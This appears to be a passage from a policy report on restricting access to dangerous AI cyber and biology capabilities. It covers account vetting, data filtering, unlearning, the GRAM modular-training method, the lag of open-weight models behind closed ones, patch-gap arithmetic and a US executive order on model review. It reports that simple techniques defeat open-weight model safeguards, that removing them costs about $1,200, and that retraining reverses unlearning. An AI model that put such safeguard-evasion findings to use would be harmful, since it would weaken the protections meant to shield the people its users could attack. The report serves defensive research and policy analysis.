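The exemption lets 6,000 people get their work done and lets through only two more malicious requests, but this count understates the danger. An exempt account's later requests also go unfiltered, so the two malicious requests could become two hundred. One of the two might come from a dishonest employee and the other from someone with a stolen password. Vetting would have detected neither person, because it only established who the customer was at the time of application.

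The example also gives each attacker only one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success, which is why developers watch accounts over time as well as judging single requests.

### Separate models for separate users

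A developer can avoid relying on filters by giving the public a model that never learned the dangerous material. For example, it can train the public model without virology papers and train a second model, with those papers included, for vetted virologists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* treats this approach, called data filtering, as the gold standard. A clever prompt cannot extract knowledge the model never learned, and retraining the model to recover that knowledge is harder than undoing a refusal.

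Data filtering gets more expensive with each user group, because five groups with different permissions need five full training runs. Few companies would pay for that at the scale of a leading model. Filtering also depends on accurate labels, since a virology paper not labeled as virology stays in the public model's training data. And it cannot cleanly separate knowledge that legitimate and harmful work share. For example, a model that had learned nothing useful for attacking software would probably be a poor programmer.

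Branching saves part of the training cost because the developer trains only one base model on the filtered data, then copies it and fine-tunes each copy on a single restricted subject. The developer still has to keep every copy running, even one that only a few dozen virologists use. A cheaper variant leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter for each subject, though an adapter may be too small to absorb a large body of knowledge.

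### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to remove part of what a trained model has learned. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on text about the forbidden subject while keeping its performance on everything else. This takes far less compute than retraining from scratch, but each group of users still needs its own altered copy of the model.

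Unlearning tends to be shallow. In a small test described below, a MaxEnt model regained almost all of the erased ability after brief retraining, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Unlearning may still deter casual users of a hosted model, but it gives little protection once an attacker can fine-tune the model, as anyone can with open weights.

### GRAM: a model in detachable parts

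*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which researchers at the company AE Studio published in July 2026 with two co-authors from Anthropic, proposes a way to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. The method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of weights that does much of its processing. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. For four subjects, the output of the layer is

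core(x) + m₁·virology(x) + m₂·cybersecurity(x) + m₃·nuclear(x) + m₄·code(x)

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer turns modules on and off for each user. Four modules allow 16 combinations.

The modules specialise because of the way training updates them:

1. On general text, training updates the core. Some of the time it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
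2. On a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process the text. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
3. Modules for other subjects stay off and learn nothing from the paper.

Developers can adjust what share of the restricted text updates the core. In a small experiment, raising this share from zero to the maximum improved the model's general performance and its performance on subjects it was meant to keep. But the core also learned more of what the developer wanted to remove, and at the maximum share, brief retraining almost completely restored the removed subjects.

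The researchers scored each model by its compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's full training needed to predict text on a subject equally well. A perfect method would score at least 1 on general text and permitted subjects, and 0 on removed ones.

They began with two million computer-written children's stories and a tiny model of 26 million parameters, treating four story topics as restricted. One prompt had a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring noise. The model wrote that he met a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and that he found tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The last column of the table gives the scores on removed topics after a short attempt to retrain the model on them.

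| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches data filtering here, but neither comes close to 0 on the removed topics. Children's stories share most of their language, so a model trained on no text about aliens can still predict much of a story about them. Branching removed more but somewhat reduced general performance.

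The more realistic test used models of 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens from each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. GRAM and branching with adapters both nearly matched data filtering on general, permitted and removed subjects, using a fifth of the training compute. As before, retraining mostly reversed the unlearning.

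When a user needed several subjects at once, GRAM's performance held steady with all the modules on, while adapters generally interfered with one another. GRAM also coped better with missing labels. When the researchers hid half the labels from models of 400 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, against 0.85 for both data filtering and adapters (lower is better). The other two methods treat unlabelled virology as general text, so what the model learns from it is available to every user. GRAM trains every module on unlabelled text. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. The result matters because no developer has accurate labels for all its training data.

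Finally, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. As the models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind and became harder to recover. This is encouraging because large models are the ones that need controls. The evidence is a little weaker because the researchers ran each method only once at the two largest sizes, and because the simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens for retraining, even though the larger models had learned from more data. Some of the apparent gain in robustness may come from keeping the attacker's data fixed as the models grew.

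Five billion parameters is also far fewer than a leading commercial model has, and the tests measured how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for whether they can break into a server or design a virus. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Overlapping abilities are probably the hardest problem. Virology has its own vocabulary and literature, but writing an exploit draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer would move into a restricted module. GRAM therefore looks more promising for biology than for cybersecurity.

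If GRAM works at scale, it would remove the main weakness of the Fable and Mythos arrangement, because a jailbreak of the public version could not reach a module that was switched off. A developer could also delete the restricted modules before publishing a model's weights. But the developer would still have to decide who gets the virology module, and a vetted virologist could still misuse it.

### What developers can deploy now

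For the near future, access control will depend mainly on controls that act while a model is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 of these into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each one's readiness on a four-point scale using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production, but this top rating requires only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. It does not mean that the control would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

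The 15 mechanisms are ready only where the company running the model wants the controls to work and the user has low or medium skill. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which makes sense because whoever operates a filter can turn it off. Fine-tuning can also remove controls inside the model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive it.

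## How much protection a restriction buys

A filter can work exactly as its developer intended and still protect very little, because attackers may soon be able to download a similar capability from someone else. Judging a restriction therefore means looking beyond the developer's own service. Four things matter:

- Harm delayed: how long attackers wait for a comparable capability, and what they would have done with it in the meantime.
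- Defensive work sped up: how many flaws defenders fix during the wait that they would otherwise have left open.
- Legitimate users shut out: who could have used the capability for defence and did not get it.
- Spread: what attackers and defenders can each do once anyone can obtain the capability.

Admitting more defenders speeds up repairs but creates more accounts for an intruder to steal. A developer that admits nobody may delay misuse the longest, but every flaw will still be unrepaired when the delay ends.

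### The lead over open-weight models

The delay usually ends when another developer publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare this with the scores of closed models from the spring. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165 in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

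The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka arrives at about three months. On 3 December the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

The two figures differ partly because Raschka used an index of general ability, while Lee and Barry looked only at cybersecurity. Raschka also compared open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, whereas Epoch's scores include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released publicly. Raschka notes that a developer may have reached the same level earlier in private. A trusted-access programme depends on that private period. The dates also matter, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, after the Epoch comparison. The gap was 64 days on that day, and it grew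 to 93 only because a month passed without a better open-weight model.

Cyber skills do not necessarily spread more slowly than general ability. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, it matched the model's overall ability to a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber ability to one from February 2026, so the cyber gap was about two months shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI's measurements in 2025 had mostly put the gap at six to ten months.

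Mythos Preview offers a more direct measurement, because Anthropic restricted a particular ability that later appeared in another model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that on a test of exploiting known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks, the rates were 4% and 6%. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

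One company cannot extend the delay much by restricting its own model when others are publishing theirs. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems, and the length of the delay depends on the fastest of them.

### Distillation as a shortcut

A frontier developer spends heavily on learning how to get good answers from a model. Distillation lets a rival skip part of that work by training its own model on those answers.

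According to Rescorla, OpenAI has reported unauthorised attempts by DeepSeek to distil its models, and Anthropic has reported attempts by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. To counter distillation, developers limit how fast an account can send queries and analyse the pattern of its requests. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies hid the origin of their queries behind proxy networks and mixed the queries with innocuous ones. Rescorla doubts that any large service can exclude all such traffic.

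It is much less clear how many months distillation saves. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to the outlet's questions. There is another explanation for GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can improve a model this way without any answers from Mythos, so stopping distillation would probably lengthen the delay but not make it permanent.

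Restricting a model makes its special abilities harder to distil, because a few dozen known customers send little traffic and bulk collection would stand out. But the same developer usually sells a public model that answers programming questions, and exploit writing depends heavily on ordinary programming. A rival can distil that general skill from the public model, then train its own model on hacking tasks.

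### A worked illustration

How much good the delay does depends on how fast defenders work. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws when the lead begins, and every h months they patch half of those still open. After T months, the share still open is

2^(−T/h)

| Months before attackers catch up (T) | Half patched every 3 months | Half patched every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
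| 2 | 63% | 89% |
| 3 | 50% | 84% |
| 6 | 25% | 71% |

With a six-month lead, fast defenders have 250 flaws left when attackers catch up, and slow ones have about 710. If access leaks after two months, perhaps because an intruder steals a vetted account, the fast defenders still have 630 open flaws and the slow ones about 890. The leak therefore leaves the fast group with 380 more open flaws but the slow group with only about 180 more, so secrecy helps most when defenders use the time to make repairs quickly.

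The result depends only on the ratio of T to h, so halving the patching time does as much good as doubling the lead. Faster patching is usually the more practical option, because Anthropic cannot choose when Z.ai publishes a model, but money and engineers can speed up patching. Very short leads achieve little. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Even defenders who patch half their flaws every three months would close only about a tenth of them in two weeks.

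The formula overstates how secure defenders are in some respects. It counts only flaws that somebody has already found, while new ones keep appearing. It also treats all flaws alike, although an attacker may need only one of the 250 that remain.

### How long patching takes

The records from Project Glasswing allow only a rough estimate of h. The two-week average for open-source maintainers would put h well under a month, but that average includes only flaws that have been fixed. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 or so serious flaws reported to them. If Anthropic had sent every report on launch day, about six weeks earlier, h would be nearly seven months. Many reports probably went out later, so h is probably shorter than that, though longer than the two-week average implies.

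A patch also doesn't protect users until they install it, and some delay doing so. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update.

Security engineers call this period the patch gap, and AI has made it more dangerous. A published fix reveals where the flaw was, but turning that information into an exploit used to require scarce specialists. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of them without help. The model also produced eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. Those exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

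Open-weight models can now do similar work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the illustration, h should therefore run until users have installed the fix. A team that writes patches quickly but distributes them slowly may even help attackers for a while.

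### Whether a few months matter

Rescorla argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". Open-weight models with their refusals removed are already in circulation, and they are good enough for many attacks. A well-funded attacker can switch to one of these if a hosted model's safeguards become too much trouble. At best, restrictions leave such an attacker with slightly worse results than a frontier model would give. Rescorla concludes that managing the risk means focusing on the downstream effects of misuse. In software, this could mean faster repairs and systems that limit the damage from a break-in. For political disinformation, Rescorla suggests better ways to show where an image or a recording came from.

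The security writer Tom Uren takes a similar view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to benign users.

Those who value the lead accept that it is temporary. AISI calls it "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. It also says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. A large jump exposes many flaws at once, so a few months of warning are more useful than after a small one. Fasano and colleagues point to the flaws that Glasswing participants found before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Slow repairs reduced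 the benefit, but once defenders fix a flaw and users install the update, nobody can exploit it there again, however good the attackers' models become.

The dispute is largely about how much it matters that attackers are "slightly behind". Rescorla's argument shows why a restriction cannot be a permanent defence, but it does not show that a five-month lead is useless to an organisation that patches quickly. The argument also applies to a growing number of people. Safeguards at least stopped less skilled attackers when removing them required knowing how to retrain a model. According to *a year to fix security*, an essay by the software developer jyn, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards, and a smaller version, GLM 5.3-flash, is affordable for anyone with some savings.

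Another objection is that the restricted models were never unusually capable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Like Schneier's similar criticism of Glasswing, this counts against restricting the search for flaws but has little bearing on exploit writing.

On balance, Rescorla seems right that most additional spending should go to faster patching. Restricting a model can give defenders a few months, but if they patch half of the remaining flaws each year, a six-month lead lets them close only 29%. The lead is still worth keeping, because without it even the fastest defenders would have every flaw open when attackers get the model.

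### Who bears the cost of exclusion

Defenders without access benefit from the delay in attackers' access, but they can't use the model to fix flaws in the meantime. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 flaws in the illustration are in software whose makers have access and patch half of the remaining flaws every three months. The other 400 are in software whose makers have no access and fix none. After six months, 150 flaws remain in the first group and all 400 in the second, for a total of 550. That is more than twice the 250 that would remain if everyone had access.

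Restrictions burden different groups in different ways. A hospital rarely writes the software it runs, so its exposure depends on whether its suppliers have access. Independent researchers can join Anthropic's lowest tier, but the tier that covers exploit development admits only organisations, so a freelancer may be unable to prove that a flaw is serious. Volunteer maintainers of free software spend time checking other people's findings. Small firms may have to pay for what the first participants received with support. jyn credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with doing a lot of good, but complains that both later became products for sale.

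Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai, in making its case for GLM-5.3, argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound within limits. An open-weight model can run on a hospital's own machines, so confidential records need not leave the building. It can also be cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, at advertised prices.

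Defenders who use open-weight models also avoid being wrongly blocked. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. However, attackers get the same model on the same day, and a hospital still needs someone to act on what the model finds. Open weights therefore reduce the harm to excluded defenders only after the restricted model's lead has ended.

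### Evidence of misuse before and after the spread

Attackers were using AI for serious operations before GLM-5.3's weights became public. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence consultancy Booz Allen, lists an espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025. It also cites reports from mid-August 2026 that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Restricting the strongest models evidently did not prevent such attacks, although it may have made them rarer or less effective.

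More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden leap in danger, and the world would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October" followed, along with a rise in reported hacks. The disclosures included flaws affecting GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

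Black October is hard to interpret because more disclosures do not necessarily mean more attacks. A successful programme for finding flaws would also produce a surge of disclosures, and Glasswing participants had been searching since April. VulnCheck's figures suggest that vulnerabilities found with AI have not so far been exploited at an unusual rate. But the figures cannot include attacks that nobody has noticed, and they do not identify the attacker's tools. The developer of an open-weight model also has no records of its use by someone who runs it privately.

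The missing evidence is mostly dates and comparison groups. To estimate what a restriction achieved, researchers would need to know when someone found each flaw, when its maintainers patched it, when users installed the patch and when attackers first used the flaw. They would need these dates for software inside and outside the access programmes, because the two groups differed before the programmes began. Microsoft and Mozilla, for example, already patched faster than most volunteers. Researchers would also need to know which applicants the developers rejected and which flaws those applicants then left unfixed.

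## Government selection of trusted parties

Until June 2026, AI developers largely decided for themselves who received their strongest models first. The US government then gained a say through Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process, and through a framework that the White House has not made public. Supporters see the process as a modest security check, while critics on the left and the right call it a licensing system that Congress never approved.

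### Executive Order 14409

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The May draft gave the government 90 days with a new model. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, a cut that helped calm a sceptical industry, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. Little else changed, and Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

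Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, deals with access to new models. It works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, consults other officials and uses the classified cyber benchmark to determine which models are covered.
2. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
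3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who receive the model early.

The 30-day period runs until the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security points out that the text does not support press accounts, which often describe a 30-day review before public release. If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March, it can pass the model to its partners, perhaps a bank and a power company, by 31 March at the latest. The order sets no date for anyone else, so the partners could keep their privileged access for years.

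The order does not define "trusted partner" either. The closest it comes to a criterion is the stated purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section instructs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers' own programmes were slow to reach defenders like these, so government involvement could help, although no hospital has a right to a place on the list.

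Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

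The government was influencing access before it had a framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and agencies then chose the first organisations to regain access to one of them. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both the company and Altman, and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

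It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it merely sent officials a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted them. In July the White House denied reports that it was choosing who got access. Officials who receive a list have much less power than officials who can strike names from it or write it themselves, yet all three arrangements would fit the order's instruction to "collaborate" on selection.

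The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access by early August. Nobody had published the criteria for approval.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day White House staff went through the text with invited companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

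Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because further training after testing could change what a model can do.

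The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The review can therefore delay a closed American model without delaying the open-weight model that will eventually match it. Given a lead of about six months, a month of government testing uses up a sixth of the time other defenders would have had. That may be worthwhile if agencies fix their own systems during the month, but a long review would leave other defenders with much less time.

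The exclusion also disadvantages the developers it exempts. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework's text published. A small company building a closed model has a similar problem because it cannot plan for a threshold it has never seen.

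On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) does not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early November, three months after its completion, the framework was still secret.

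### Whether the process is licensing in fact

The claim that the United States now licenses frontier models appeared within weeks of the order. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning technology think tank, called the voluntary programme a licensing regime in disguise on the day GPT-5.6 came out. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. Their argument has four steps:

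1. The government has shown that it can take a model off the market without a licensing law, as it did to Anthropic in June.
2. Other developers therefore expect trouble if they refuse a request.
3. They wait for the government's agreement before a broad release, as OpenAI did.
4. If a company cannot in practice sell a product without the government's agreement, the government is licensing that product.

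The first step is historically accurate, though the legal basis for the June action is a separate dispute. The Center for American Progress says that action starkly contradicted the order's promise not to create licensing. It did go against the spirit of the promise. But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Officials could therefore disclaim licensing on 2 June and use export controls on 12 June without breaking the order.

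The second step is an inference about motives. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and OpenAI almost certainly knew what had just happened to its main rival. Just Security offers another explanation, that large developers benefit from the arrangement because the government's approval makes them look responsible and a process they helped design can keep smaller competitors out. If this is right, the big companies may need little coercion. Firms outside the arrangement would still be excluded, and they would have less hope that an insider would challenge the process in court.

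There is little evidence for the third step. The best example is GPT-5.6, but OpenAI limited that model five weeks before the framework existed. The public does not know whether any developer has since released a covered model over the government's objections. A single such release, without retaliation, would be strong evidence that the process is voluntary.

The fourth step is partly a matter of definition. Applicants for a driving licence know what the test involves and can retake it if they fail. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what an AI developer must do to pass. On this view, developers need permission, which is the main burden of licensing, but lack the predictability that usually comes with it.

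The licensing claim is therefore convincing for June and July 2026, and plausible but unproven for the period since August. The government could help settle the question by publishing the framework and a list of its completed reviews.

Some critics have the opposite complaint. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous threshold, and criticizes the order for stopping short of a mandatory system. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to join.

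### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration defends acting by executive order largely on grounds of speed, since new frontier models arrive every few weeks or months and Congress rarely legislates that quickly. The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a framework, and they met the deadline. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* defends the result as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks without a mandatory licence. The White House has kept to voluntary methods since. At the end of September, six developers signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

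Officials have said less in defence of secrecy. One told reporters that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. The order suggests better reasons. It requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, and a developer might refuse to share an unreleased model if competitors could learn about it from the government's papers. Publishing the cyber benchmark could also show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the United States most, and let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

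These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the whole framework. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and points to export law, where the government has published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can check a key's length, but testers have to run a model to find out whether it can write exploits. De Mooy also warns against relying on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but misses abilities that later training can add with little extra computing. Still, the government could announce that a model's ability to build a working exploit without human help triggers a review, and keep the exploits used in its test secret.

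Publishing the list of partners is harder to justify, because it would tell attackers whose accounts are worth stealing. But Anthropic and OpenAI both named many of their first participants, which suggests that they thought the risk was manageable. The government could publish its selection criteria without this risk, because it would not have to name anybody.

### A rival firm, a political party and a refused model

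Whether secret selection is tolerable depends on how it handles cases in which officials might be mistaken or biased. Three are particularly difficult.

Suppose two companies sell security software to hospitals. One becomes a trusted partner and spends three months using a new model to find flaws in its product. The other doesn't hear about the programme until its competitor advertises the results. The government may have left the second company out for a good reason, such as weak protection of the company's accounts, or because its competitor knew somebody in Washington. Just Security cites a law firm that noticed the lack of criteria and advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming partners, which suggests that without a published standard, selection may depend partly on which companies ask.

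Published criteria would help an excluded firm most, because it could then fix its security and apply. A written reason and an appeal would catch mistakes. A court could in principle review the decision too, but it might rule only after a broad release had made the dispute pointless. An end date for early access would limit the damage from an unfair selection, since a firm can survive a competitor's one-month head start more easily than a year-long one.

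The second case comes from the Center for American Progress. Suppose the administration quietly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The party in power could defend the choice by saying that hackers target campaigns, which is true, but the same reason would justify admitting its opponents. A right to appeal is of little use here because the excluded party may not know about the decision. It needs to know before the election who has been admitted. The best rule for this case is that the government must admit both committees or neither, and disclose the decision promptly. If parts of the list of trusted partners must stay secret, somebody outside the White House, perhaps an inspector general or leaders of both parties in Congress, should still see all of it.

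In the third case, the government tests a new model and asks the developer not to release it, without explaining why. The testers may have found a serious danger, may have run out of time, or may favour a competitor. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while a company in which his family has invested releases its own. The developer can't tell from the request which reason applies, and after June it has reason to think that refusing would harm it.

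De Mooy proposes a firm deadline with release as the default. If the government wanted a longer restriction, it would have to cite a law that allowed one, give its reasons in writing with only narrow redactions, and let another authority hear an appeal. A developer that disagreed could then challenge a definite decision in court. Currently, it has only an informal request, which is difficult to challenge.

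Releasing a model by default after a 30-day review carries a risk, because testers might need 35 days to find something terrible. The risk is smaller for hosted models than for open-weight models, because a developer can still withdraw a hosted model after release. A short extension for a specific, documented concern would cover most of the remaining cases. The extension would need a fixed limit, or officials could use it to restore the 90-day review in the May draft.

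Deadlines and appeals cannot prevent every abuse, because officials can still write criteria that only a friend meets. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the order that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Safeguards make such favouritism easier to detect and harder to carry out, and they protect companies from future administrations as well as the present one.

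### What Congress could change

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress and Anthropic had drafted a fourth, but none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three congressional proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico published a confidential version that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the draft's terms.

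| Proposal | Who could block a model | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; most measures start after 18 months |
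| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, if the government proves its case | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |

These bills would have affected the GPT-5.6 launch differently. The MONITOR Act would have legally required OpenAI to get approval. This would openly have been a licensing system, and the company would at least have known whose approval it needed. Under Anthropic's bill, OpenAI could have refused to limit the launch, and officials would have had to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act fall between these two. They would not have required approval for every launch, but an informal request from a government with the legal power to block one would still have put pressure on OpenAI.

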